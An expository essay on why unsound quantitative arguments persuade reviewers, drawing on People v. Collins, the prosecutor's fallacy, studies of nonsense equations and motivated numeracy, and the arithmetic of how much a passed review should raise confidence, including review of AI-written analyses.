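# Human review of persuasive but unsound quantitative arguments

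## What makes a quantitative argument convincing without being sound

A quantitative argument supports its conclusion with numbers, probabilities or a mathematical proof. Courts, journals, hospitals and companies act on such arguments, usually after asking somebody to review them. People now also have to review quantitative arguments written by AI systems. Review is hard because readers can find an argument entirely convincing even when one of its premises is false or one of its steps does not follow. A single robbery trial in Los Angeles can supply most of the terms needed to describe this problem.

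### People v. Collins

On 18 June 1964 somebody pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in an alley in San Pedro and took her purse. She looked up and saw a young blonde woman running away. A neighbour, John Bass, saw a woman with a dark blonde ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and a moustache. Police later arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins, who roughly fitted the description and drove a yellow Lincoln with a white top. The identification evidence at the trial was weak, because Brooks could not identify Janet, and Bass identified Malcolm but admitted that he had been unsure at an earlier police lineup.

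The prosecutor then called an instructor of mathematics from a state college, who explained the product rule: if events are independent, the probability that all of them happen is the product of their separate probabilities. The chance of rolling two twos in a row with a die, for instance, is 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/36. The prosecutor asked the instructor whether his specialty allowed him to say how common yellow cars were. It did not, so the prosecutor proposed the probabilities himself.

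| Characteristic | Probability the prosecutor assigned |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1/10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1/4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1/10 |
| Woman with blonde hair | 1/3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1/10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1/1000 |

The product of the six fractions is 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor presented this as the chance that any couple would share the defendants' characteristics, and he invited the jury to infer that the chance the defendants were innocent was also only 1 in 12 million. He added that he thought the true figure was closer to one in a billion. The jury convicted after five ballots. Malcolm appealed, and in *People v. Collins* (1968), the Supreme Court of California reversed his conviction by six votes to one.

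The court's plainest objection was that the prosecution offered no evidence that one car in ten was partly yellow, or for any of the other five fractions. The prosecutor even told the jurors that they could substitute their own estimates. The court doubted that anyone could ever compile such evidence, since nobody can determine afterwards which people and cars might have been at the scene. Fairley and Mosteller (1974) were more optimistic in *A Conversation About Collins*, a dialogue between an imaginary lawyer and an imaginary statistician. They suggested that the prosecution could have counted a thousand cars in the neighbourhood at the right time of day and looked at how often the characteristics appeared together. In their illustration, such a survey might have put the frequency between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Even at 1 in 100,000, such couples would be more than a hundred times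 as common as the prosecutor had claimed.

The multiplication was also faulty. The product rule, as the instructor stated it, works only if the characteristics are independent, meaning that the presence of one doesn't change the probability of the others. The instructor acknowledged this condition, but nobody showed that it held, and it fairly obviously did not. Most men with beards also have moustaches, so multiplying 1/4 by 1/10 partly counts the same fact twice. And a car containing a blonde woman and a bearded Black man almost certainly contains an interracial couple, so the last factor should be close to 1. Correcting that factor alone changes the result from 1 in 12 million to about 1 in 12,000.

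There is a more charitable reading. The product rule has a second form for events that do depend on each other:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) means the probability of B given that A is the case. Fairley and Mosteller illustrate it with two young men and three old men, one of the old men being a plumber. The chance of drawing an old man is 3/5, and the chance that an old man from this group is the plumber is 1/3, so the chance of drawing an old plumber is 3/5 × 1/3 = 1/5, which is right. (Multiplying 3/5 by the overall share of plumbers, 1/5, would give 3/25, which is wrong.) Now read the prosecutor's table from the bottom up. Perhaps 1 in 1000 couples who drove was interracial, perhaps 1 in 10 of *those* included a Black man with a beard, perhaps 1 in 3 of *those* included a blonde woman, and so on. On this reading the multiplication is correct. The inputs remain guesses,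 but a reviewer who threw the argument out for its dependent factors alone would have rejected it for a fault that the prosecutor could have repaired by relabelling his table. Students, the two authors complain, tend to do just that and then consider the case closed.

### The transposed conditional

Even if 1 in 12 million had been exactly right, it would have been the probability that a couple picked at random fits the description. The jury needed the probability that a couple who fits the description is innocent. Treating the first as the second is called transposing the conditional. Lawyers also call it the prosecutor's fallacy, a term that *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) traces to Thompson and Schumann in 1987. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) writes the mistake as taking P(E | I) for P(I | E), where E is the evidence and I is innocence.

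*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* gives an example of a convincing but unsound argument. A witness says that a thief in a city of two million people has red hair and brown eyes. Two hundred residents match that description, and the police charge one of them. If the witness is right and there is no other evidence, 199 of the 200 matching people are innocent, so the probability that this defendant is innocent is 99.5%. The probability that a randomly chosen innocent resident would match is about 1 in 10,000. Both numbers are correct, but a prosecutor who presents the second as the probability of innocence understates that probability by a factor of almost ten thousand.

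The mistake is common well outside courtrooms, including among professionals. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022) lists the general public, the media, lawyers, jurors and judges as people who make it. In research it usually involves the p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. People misread it as the probability that there is no real effect, and the same work notes that the mistake is harder to notice in this form.

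In an appendix to its opinion the Supreme Court of California tried to show what the prosecutor's number would mean if everybody accepted it. Let p be 1 in 12 million and let N be the number of couples who might have been at the scene. If each couple independently has probability p of fitting the description, then

P(at least one couple fits) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

P(exactly one couple fits) = N × p × (1 − p)^(N − 1)

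The witnesses saw one such couple, so at least one exists. The probability that there is also another is therefore the difference between the two expressions divided by the first of them. When N is about 12 million, N × p equals 1, and both (1 − p)^N and the probability of exactly one fitting couple come very close to 1/e, where e is the constant 2.718. The result is

(1 − 2/e) / (1 − 1/e) ≈ 0.42

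The prosecution's own figure implied a chance of over 40% (the court wrote 41 percent) that a second couple matched the description as well as the Collinses did.

This reply is elegant, but Fairley and Mosteller point out that 0.42 follows only if N, the number of couples the robbers could have come from, is about 12 million. Nothing about the figure 1 in 12 million requires that. If the pool was 250,000 couples, the same formula gives a probability of about 0.01 that a second couple fits. With three million couples, it gives about 0.12. The court said that nobody could determine N and put it only at more than several million. A reader might still find the appendix useful, but its main result depends on a choice of N that the court had no evidence for.

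The figure of 0.42 is also not the probability that the Collinses were innocent, since a second matching couple need not be the guilty one. *Forensic identification*, a 2012 paper, addresses the question of guilt through what the literature calls the island problem. One culprit among N + 1 people has a certain trait, everyone else has it with probability p, and a suspect turns out to have it. If the police picked the suspect at random and have no other evidence, the probability of guilt is 1 / (1 + N × p), because the culprit certainly has the trait and on average N × p innocent people have it as well. We can therefore conclude very little from the rarity of a description without knowing how many couples could have committed the crime. With 12 million other couples and the prosecutor's p of 1 in 12 million, the probability of guilt is one half. With 250,000 other couples and the same p, it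 is 98%. With 12 million other couples and a p of 1 in 12,000, it is about one in a thousand.

Two of these faults recurred thirty years later in the English trial of Sally Clark, whom a jury convicted of murdering her two infant sons. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) explained that a medical witness squared the risk of one cot death without showing that such deaths are independent, and that press reports misinterpreted the result, 1 in 73 million, as the chance that the deaths were accidental.

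### Valid, sound, true and persuasive

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, an argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A valid argument can still have false premises. The encyclopedia's example is that every toaster is made of gold and anything made of gold is a time machine, so every toaster is a time machine. A sound argument is valid and has only true premises, so its conclusion is true. According to notes on logic from Stanford University, it makes no sense to call an argument true or false, because truth is a property of statements. If an argument concludes with a probability, the statement to judge is the one about the probability. For example, "The defendants are innocent with probability 1 in 12 million" can be false even if the defendants are guilty.

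An argument is persuasive if it makes its audience believe the conclusion, whether or not it is sound. Validity, truth and soundness can each occur without persuasiveness. The toaster argument is valid and persuades nobody. Collins's lawyer objected at the trial that the mathematician's testimony rested on unfounded assumptions, which was true but did not persuade the trial judge, who overruled the objection. The court's reply to the transposed conditional may well be sound but unpersuasive, at least in the form that does not depend on N, which is that the frequency with which random couples match is not the probability of guilt. The court thought that few defence lawyers, and certainly few jurors, could be expected to grasp this point.

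An unsound argument can also have a true conclusion. The Collinses may have robbed Juanita Brooks. The day after the robbery, Malcolm paid $35 in traffic fines, about the sum in the purse, and the couple gave the police different accounts of where the money came from. A reviewer who finds the flaw in the probability calculation has removed one reason to believe they were guilty but has not weakened that other evidence.

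### Where errors sit

Errors in quantitative arguments sit in different places, and finding them takes different kinds of work.

- Arithmetic. Collins had no error here. The six fractions do multiply to 1 in 12 million, and anybody with a calculator can confirm it.
- A single step. One line fails to follow from the lines before it, as when somebody multiplies the share of men with moustaches by the share with beards to get the share with both. A reviewer has to know the rule and the conditions under which it holds. In a long proof the bad step may be one line among hundreds.
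- An assumption. The argument takes something for granted that is false or that nobody has supported, such as the claim that one car in ten is partly yellow. Rereading the argument will not help much, because the evidence is out in the street.
- The fit of the model to the world. A model is a simplified mathematical description, and the prosecutor's model treated the witnesses' description as certain. But Brooks could not say whether the woman had a ponytail, and the driver might have worn a false beard. Even a perfect calculation would have concerned couples who matched the testimony, who might not have resembled the robbers.
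- The reading of the result. Everything up to the last number may be correct while the sentence that puts the number into words makes a different claim. The transposed conditional sits here.

These categories overlap. The problem with beards and moustaches could be called a bad step or a false assumption of independence, and the choice matters little. The list does show how narrow the mathematician's contribution was. He stated the product rule correctly and acknowledged that he could not supply the probabilities. The errors lay in the numbers the prosecutor put into the rule and in what he told the jury about the result, so an expert who checked only the mathematics could have approved the argument.

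### The reviewer's errors

A reviewer who must pass or reject an argument can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Reviewer passes it | Reviewer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | Correct pass | False alarm |
| Unsound argument | Miss | Correct rejection |

The miss rate is the share of unsound arguments that a reviewer passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound arguments that a reviewer rejects. Both measures come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who must spot inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also applies it to monitoring AI systems, and asks whether overseers can detect the relevant cues at all, since lapses of attention, weak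 motivation and gaps in training all make detection harder.

A reviewer's miss rate and false-alarm rate mean little separately, because a reviewer can bring either one to zero by rejecting everything or passing everything. A reviewer who becomes stricter will usually miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms, while one who understands the material better can reduce both. The rates also vary with the kind of error, and the same person may catch nearly every arithmetic slip but miss nearly every transposed conditional.

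The base rate is how common something is before considering the evidence. In the example of the red-haired thief, it is one guilty person in two million. For a reviewer, it is the share of submitted arguments that are unsound. The probability that an argument is sound, given that it passed review, depends on this share as well as on how often the reviewer passes sound arguments and how often they pass unsound ones.

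Some of the arguments reviewers now receive come from large language models. These are computer programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. They can produce a statistical analysis or a proof in the fluent style of an expert, whether or not the steps follow.

A common safeguard is a human in the loop, who must approve, correct or reject an output before it takes effect. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn lawmakers about the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a human to the process. That person may not be good at the part the algorithm gets wrong. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight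 "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. The Collins jury had full power to reject the prosecutor's calculation, but that power did not help its members see what was wrong with it. People who review a machine's output may also be subject to automation bias, the tendency to give such output more weight than its reliability warrants and to check it less.

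## Why unsound mathematics persuades

Some people accept unsound mathematics because they cannot follow it, so they judge it by other things, such as how technical it looks. Others could follow every line but stop at the first answer that comes to mind, which is wrong. The jurors in *People v. Collins* may have included both kinds. An expert's explanation can help people who cannot follow the argument, but those who could find the error and haven't looked need a reason to check.

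### Readers who cannot follow the mathematics

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics into social science in mid-career and came to suspect that researchers there sometimes used equations mainly to impress. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested whether equations impress readers. He recruited 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Most had a master's degree, 12% had a PhD, and about a third had read more than a hundred research reports. Participants read the abstracts of two real papers, one on food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and one on how a criminal record affects people looking for work, and rated the quality of each study from 0 to 100.

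One of the two abstracts, chosen at random, ended with an additional sentence, which announced a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects" and gave its equation:

TPP = T0 − fT0df² − fTPdf

Eriksson had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for. He subtracted each person's rating of the plain abstract from their rating of the one with the equation.

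| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The equation helped both abstracts by about the same amount. The effect is modest, since the individual differences had a standard deviation of 21 points and many people preferred the abstract without the equation. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than a hundred research reports as among those who had read between ten and a hundred.

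Accounts of the study disagree about whether nonsense equations impressed the medical graduates, and the experiment included too few of them (16) to settle the question. Eriksson's abstract groups them with the mathematicians and scientists, among whom he did not find the effect. Good Authority's *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2013), an online summary, counts them among the people who were impressed and calls this disturbing. Their average of +3.0 has a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true averages that fit the data) from about −5.5 to +11.5, which includes both no effect and an effect as large as the one among humanities graduates.

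The mathematicians and scientists' average of −1.3 is indistinguishable from zero, so the equation did not impress them, but they didn't mark the abstract down for it either. An irrelevant equation should make a reader trust the research less. A reviewer who is indifferent to it will pass the paper just as an admiring reviewer would.

When the linguist Mark Liberman discussed the experiment in Language Log's *Prestigious nonsense, tendentious frames*, several readers objected to it. They pointed out that the participants earned 50 cents for about five minutes of work and may not have tried very hard. The equation was also not absurd in itself, and only somebody who knew the psychological term "sequential effects" could be sure that it didn't belong. The best objection was that abstracts often mention work that only the full paper presents. A reader might reasonably think that a working mathematical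 model of such an unpromising subject would be impressive, and trust the journal's referees to have checked that the paper contained one. The higher ratings would then reflect a fair guess about the rest of the paper, though it is less clear why graduates in mathematics and science did not make the same guess. Liberman himself concluded only that irrelevant mathematics can sometimes impress readers who do not understand it. He did not think the study showed that this matters much to how the public receives science.

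A direct replication is hard to find, but related experiments have tested other kinds of technical decoration. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people explanations of psychological phenomena and added irrelevant information about the brain to some of them. According to Eriksson, non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with this information, whereas neuroscientists found them no more satisfying or even less so. Resisting the effect seems to require expertise, as Liberman points out that familiarity at the level of a college course was not enough in this study.

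The evidence on graphs is weaker. In *Blinded with Science*, Tal and Wansink (2016) described a new drug to participants and showed some of them a simple chart that only repeated the text. They reported that the chart made people more likely to believe the drug worked, and that a chemical formula had a similar effect. Dragicevic and Jansen's *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2018) repeated the chart experiment four times, with 623 people in total, and found that text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less so. If anything, the chart slightly helped people understand how well the drug worked.

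These results are compatible because almost anyone can read a simple chart, and readers who can judge a decorative element for themselves have no reason to be awed by it. They do not show that everything scientific-looking makes a claim more convincing. The evidence that irrelevant equations persuade readers comes mainly from one modest effect in one online sample.

### Awe, slippage and avoidance

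*The Guru Effect* (2010), by the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, offers one explanation of why something unintelligible can make an argument look better. When a speaker we trust says something difficult, we usually assume that it is worth the effort of working out. If we then fail to understand it, we can conclude either that there was nothing in it or that it was too deep for us, and our trust in the speaker pushes us towards the second conclusion. Admirers then strengthen one another's confidence by sharing their admiration, although none of them has understood the passage.

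This explanation predicts that obscurity will impress readers only when they already trust the source. The same passage from an unknown writer should look like bad writing. Eriksson's participants had no famous author to trust, so if the guru effect influenced them, they must have trusted mathematics itself or science in general. Eriksson leaves open whether people are especially impressed by mathematics and neuroscience or by anything they do not understand. Testing the effect of an irrelevant sentence of legal Latin might help to distinguish these possibilities.

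The economist Paul Romer coined the word "mathiness" in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015) for theory that mixes words and symbols but leaves room for slippage between the result proved in symbols and the claim made in words. In good mathematical theory, he argued, the two are tightly linked. Suppose an economist writes down a model in which a variable called "trust" rises with trade, proves this correctly, and then gives advice about trust between actual people. The algebra may be perfect, but the advice depends on whether the variable resembles trust between people. Eriksson similarly criticizes social scientists who uncritically take the properties of a model for properties of the world.

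The two accounts differ on who is at risk. If the guru effect is the only cause, people who understand the mathematics should be safe. Mathiness can mislead them as well, because they may check the algebra, find it correct, and never ask whether the word in the conclusion means what the symbol meant. Romer also predicted that readers will stop taking mathematical papers seriously, even sound ones, if they too often waste effort telling mathiness from real theory. Authors will then have less reason to get the links between words and symbols right.

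There is some evidence that equations put biologists off. *Heavy Use of Equations Impedes Communication Among Biologists* (Fawcett and Higginson, 2012) reports that in ecology and evolution papers, each additional equation per page of main text was associated with 28% fewer citations overall and 35% fewer from non-theoretical papers. Equations in an appendix showed no such association. This is a correlation, and papers with many equations may have narrower subjects, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that equations make research more influential in general.

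It does not contradict Eriksson, however, because rating and citing are different acts. A reader can give a higher mark to an abstract without understanding it, but a biologist who wants to build on a paper has to know what it found. Somebody may therefore admire a paper full of equations and never use it. If so, unintelligible mathematics is most dangerous when people have to give a verdict but do not have to use the argument afterwards, which is the position of many jurors and reviewers.

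### Readers who can follow the mathematics

Most adults can do the arithmetic in the next example. A disease affects 1% of the people who come for screening. The test detects 80% of those who have the disease and gives a false positive for 9.6% of those who do not. How likely is a person who tests positive to have the disease?

Many people give an answer near 80%, which is the probability of a positive test given illness. They have transposed the conditional and ignored the base rate of 1%. The correct calculation divides the share of people who are ill and test positive by the share of all people who test positive:

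(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 0.08

The answer is about 8%. The same problem can be stated in numbers of people. Out of 1,000 people screened, 10 are ill, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, about 95 also test positive. So about 103 people test positive, and 8 of them are ill.

Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. They are easier to use because they already include the base rate. The 95 false positives far outnumber the 8 true ones because 990 people were healthy, and the reader does not have to remember to multiply by that share. This works only if the counts all come from one group of people. "80 out of 100 ill people" and "96 out of 1,000 healthy people" come from separate groups and omit the base rate, so they are no easier to use than the percentages.

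*How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) compared the two formats over a series of such problems. Participants reasoned correctly in 16% of cases with probabilities and 46% with natural frequencies. A later meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017) found lower figures, about 4% and 24%. The improvement is large and takes almost no effort, so anybody who presents such an argument to a jury or a patient should probably use natural frequencies. On the later figures, though, about three in four people still get the problem wrong with natural frequencies.

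### When the counts mislead

Counts are not always the safer format. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults a problem about a fictional experiment. In it, researchers try a new skin cream on one group of patients with a rash, leave another group without it, and count how many in each group are better or worse after two weeks. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024) uses the same problem and gives its four numbers.

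| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Were the people who used the cream more likely to get better than those who did not, or more likely to get worse? Most people take one of two short cuts. They may look only at the top row, where 223 is much more than 75, and conclude that the cream works. That ignores what happens to rashes without any treatment. Or they may look only at the first column, where 223 is much more than 107, and conclude the same. That ignores the fact that more than twice as many people used the cream. The right method is to compare the proportions:

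With the cream: 223 / (223 + 75) ≈ 75% got better

Without the cream: 107 / (107 + 21) ≈ 84% got better

People who used the cream did worse. (Not by much, admittedly. A standard significance test on these numbers gives a p-value just under 0.05, so a cautious statistician would want more data before throwing the cream away.)

Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both short cuts would lead to the wrong answer. Across all versions of the problem, 59% of participants answered incorrectly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. Readers need to convert counts to percentages here, the reverse of what the screening problem requires. In both problems, it helps to show readers the right comparison directly so that they don't have to work it out.

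Yu and Opfer used number lines to help participants see the two proportions directly. They drew a line of equal length for each group and coloured it to show the shares of good and bad outcomes. In an experiment with 1,000 American adults, 43% of those who saw the table first answered correctly, compared with 56% of those who saw the lines first. The gain was about the same for political and non-political versions of the problem.

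Their abstract, however, wrongly describes this as "75 percent greater accuracy". The 75% is the increase in the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, after adjustment for other variables. Accuracy itself rose by 13 percentage points, or about 30% of its original level. The mistake is in the abstract's wording, not the statistics, and the results section describes the odds correctly. Peer review did not correct the error, even though the paper is about how people misread numbers.

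### The same numbers about gun control

Half of the versions that Kahan and colleagues prepared were about gun control instead of rashes. The table showed how many cities had seen crime go up or down, both among cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns and among cities that had not. The four numbers were the same as before. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the correct answer was sometimes that cities with a ban were more likely to see crime fall and sometimes that they were more likely to see it rise. Each participant saw only one version.

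The researchers wanted to compare two explanations of why the public disagrees about matters of fact. One is that people do not understand science and statistics well enough. If so, liberals and conservatives who are good with numbers should mostly read the table correctly and agree about what it shows. The other explanation, which the researchers favoured, is that people protect their standing in the groups they belong to. An ordinary citizen's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on crime or on the law, but a citizen who holds an opinion their group rejects may lose friends. If this explanation is right, people who are better with numbers might use that skill to defend their group's position, and so disagree more.

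The researchers measured numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with quantitative information, with nine short word problems. Higher numeracy helped both liberals and conservatives interpret the skin cream data, but on gun control it helped mainly those whose side the data favoured. The researchers used a statistical model to compare people who solved seven problems with people who solved three. For conservative Republicans, the higher score raised the chance of a correct answer by 21 percentage points when the data showed that crime had risen after a ban, but by only 3 points when the data showed that it had fallen. For liberal Democrats, the increase was 32 points when crime had fallen and 11 when it had risen. The 3-point and 11-point increases were too small to distinguish from zero.

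Among people with low numeracy, those who would welcome the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those who would not. Among people with high numeracy, the gap was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues call this pattern motivated numeracy.

In their explanation, a glance at the table suggests a wrong answer. Readers who like that answer have no reason to continue, so they give it. Readers who dislike it look harder, and can find the correct answer if they are good enough with numbers. Skilled readers therefore get the problem right when they dislike the first impression and wrong when they like it, while nearly everyone without the skill gets it wrong either way. People in this account stop checking at different points but don't distort the numbers, which may be why it sounds so plausible. It will be familiar to anyone who has found an arithmetic mistake only because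 a bill was too high.

A participant with average politics and average numeracy was 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed that crime had risen than when it had fallen. The researchers had not expected this, and suggested that many people of all political views assumed a ban would be ineffective. If so, people's existing beliefs about gun control affected how they read the table, apart from any group loyalty.

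### Did the finding replicate?

After motivated numeracy became famous, other researchers soon tried to reproduce it, and some of the early attempts led to an argument about what counts as a replication. In an August 2017 email, reprinted in *Dan Kahan tells this story* (2018) on Andrew Gelman's blog, Kahan complained to two researchers who had reported a failure that it was misleading to call their result a failed replication. He wrote that their study differed from his in sample size and in how much its participants varied in numeracy and ideology.

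Motivated numeracy is a difference between two differences, which is hard to measure. In the original study, the gap between the two political sides was 20 points wider among highly numerate people, but the margin of error was 16 points, so the true figure could have been as low as 4. A much smaller study could easily miss the effect. The margin of error is also a reason to be careful with the original finding.

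Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to meet this objection. They used a panel representative of the US population, after one of the original researchers had agreed that it was representative enough. They preregistered their analysis and used a sample of 2,355 people, twice as large as the original. Participants saw a table with the same four numbers in a story about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

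People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped almost equally whether it suited them or not. On gun control, the original topic, the results leaned in the opposite direction from the original pattern. Political loyalty made a difference of 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and about 2 points among those above it, although this contrast could be due to chance. Only the story about taxes showed anything like the original pattern, and that could also be due to chance.

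Stagnaro and colleagues also list earlier replication attempts by other teams, counting one success (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. The count depends on what a replication is expected to find. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues asked participants about immigration policy. They report that they reproduced the effect, but that highly numerate people were no more polarised than others. Stagnaro and colleagues count this study as a failure, which seems reasonable because greater polarisation among the numerate was the surprising part of the original result.

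Yu and Opfer did not find motivated numeracy when they sorted people by political identity, and they mention another large replication, with 3,000 participants, that found no general effect. They did find it in an unplanned analysis that sorted people by their prior beliefs about the topic. This held even for the skin cream, because people had beliefs about that too, and a majority expected a new cream to make rashes worse. Perhaps numerate people look again at results that surprise them, whatever their politics. That would be a much more ordinary habit than defending one's political group, and often a sensible one.

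There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on that analysis. Stagnaro and colleagues also tested whether numeracy helped more when the correct answer matched people's earlier beliefs, and found no such difference in a better sample. Yu and Opfer's more numerate participants also, strangely, did worse than others when the correct answer was that crime or rashes had decreased. Some participants may have favoured that answer without working through the table and been right by luck.

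Together, the replications support the simpler half of the original finding, that people read a table more accurately when they like the result. The more alarming half, that people who are good with numbers are the most partisan readers, has not held up well.

*Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* (2026) distinguishes confirmation bias, accepting congenial evidence too easily, from disconfirmation bias, examining uncongenial evidence too severely. The first leads a reviewer to pass unsound arguments for conclusions they like (misses), and the second leads them to reject sound arguments for conclusions they dislike (false alarms). Many people will have both biases, and their overall miss rate might look ordinary because extra misses on welcome conclusions are offset by fewer misses on unwelcome ones. To notice the bias, one would have to calculate the rates separately for welcome and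 unwelcome conclusions.

### What numerical skill protects against

Numerate people do make fewer mistakes with numbers. They did better on the skin-cream problem in the original study and on a range of political topics in the largest American replication. *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting* (2025) extends this finding to ordinary news stories about science, where a common error is to mistake correlation for causation. The participants were students at American public colleges who read mainly about health, and according to the paper, the benefit might disappear with subjects such as guns or climate change.

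The benefit of numeracy does not seem to disappear, at least on climate change. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024) reports that more numerate people had a lower absolute bias, meaning that their judgments strayed less from the evidence overall. But numeracy did not weaken the link between people's attitudes and the direction of their bias. Stagnaro and colleagues found much the same with their tables. More skilled people were right more often, but the advantage of a welcome answer was no smaller for them overall than for others.

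Highly numerate people also make many errors when politics is not involved. In the original study, which used a national sample, only 48% of the people in the top half for numeracy got the skin cream problem right, though it involved a table with just four numbers. Among those in roughly the top tenth, 75% got it right, compared with 57% on gun control.

They could probably do the arithmetic, which consists of two divisions. The numeracy test includes several questions written to suggest an immediate wrong answer, so a high score depends partly on whether people distrust their first idea and check it. Some of the benefit of "numerical skill" may therefore come from this habit and not from knowing more mathematics. If so, we should not expect a course in statistics to produce the whole benefit. These studies compared people who already differed in skill, and who surely differed in other ways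 as well. None of them taught people mathematics and then measured whether they became harder to fool. Eriksson likewise cautions that something other than mathematical training might explain why the equation did not sway his graduates.

Professional reviewers know far more than most participants in these experiments and usually have more time, but their task is also harder. Every participant given the skin cream table could see all the relevant numbers and knew there was a question to answer. A reviewer of a forty-page analysis has to notice the question first, and may then find that the document omits the number needed to answer it, such as the size of the untreated group.

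## How much a convincing argument should change a belief

When a reviewer carefully reads a forty-page analysis and finds nothing wrong, the result is less reassuring the more often that reviewer also finds nothing wrong with unsound analyses. The calculation is the same as in the disease screening example.

### What a passed review is worth

The calculation is easiest in odds, here the ratio of sound arguments to unsound ones. Even odds are 1, or a probability of 50%. After a reviewer passes the argument,

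new odds = old odds × (1 − false-alarm rate) / miss rate

A reviewer with a false-alarm rate of 5% checks 200 arguments, half of them sound, and passes 95 of the sound ones. If her miss rate is 70%, she also passes 70 of the unsound ones. Then 95 of the 165 arguments she passes are sound, or about 58%, so her approval raises confidence in an argument by only about eight points, from 50%. If her miss rate is 10%, she passes just 10 unsound arguments, and about 90% of the arguments she passes are sound.

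| Share of submitted arguments that are sound | Share sound after a pass, 70% miss rate | Share sound after a pass, 10% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 51% |
| 50% | 58% | 90% |
| 90% | 92% | 99% |

When nine submissions in ten are unsound, an argument that even the careful reviewer approves has only an even chance of being sound. The lax reviewer's rejections, however, are informative. Of the same 200 arguments, she rejects 5 sound ones and 30 unsound ones, so an argument she rejects has only a one in seven chance of being sound.

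Adding reviewers has limited benefit. Eight reviewers who each have a 70% miss rate would together do slightly better than one with a 10% miss rate, but only if their mistakes are independent. Reviewers with the same training who read the same text probably miss many of the same errors. If all eight have to approve an argument, and each has an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, they will reject about a third of sound arguments.

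These figures are about soundness, and an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. If half of the unsound arguments do, then 75% of all the conclusions are true before review. Among the arguments that the lax reviewer approves, 79% have true conclusions, compared with 95% for the careful reviewer.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Sometimes the conclusion of an argument is a probability, often a very small one. Analysts might calculate, for example, that an experiment has one chance in a billion of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of catastrophe if the analysts' argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the statement that the argument is sound. Then

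P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The first term, which covers the case where the argument is sound, is then about one in a billion, and the second, which covers the case where it is flawed, is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the analysts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake. Refining their calculation to one in a trillion would hardly change the total, but halving the chance of a flaw would roughly halve it.

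The correction matters only for extreme probabilities. A claimed risk of one in ten stays at about one in ten. Doubt about an argument raises an estimate that is close to zero, because almost any other value is higher. By the same reasoning, doubt lowers an estimate that is very close to one.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study that found about 6 retractions per 100,000 biomedical articles. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 and 10 per thousand if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many seriously flawed papers are never retracted.

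The flaw may also be in the theory or model behind the calculation. Ord and colleagues separate the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculation, and a sound argument needs all three to be correct. The designers of the 1954 nuclear test Castle Bravo expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the effect of lithium-7. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years before physicists knew that radioactive decay heats the planet from within, so a reviewer in his day could have checked every line without finding the problem.

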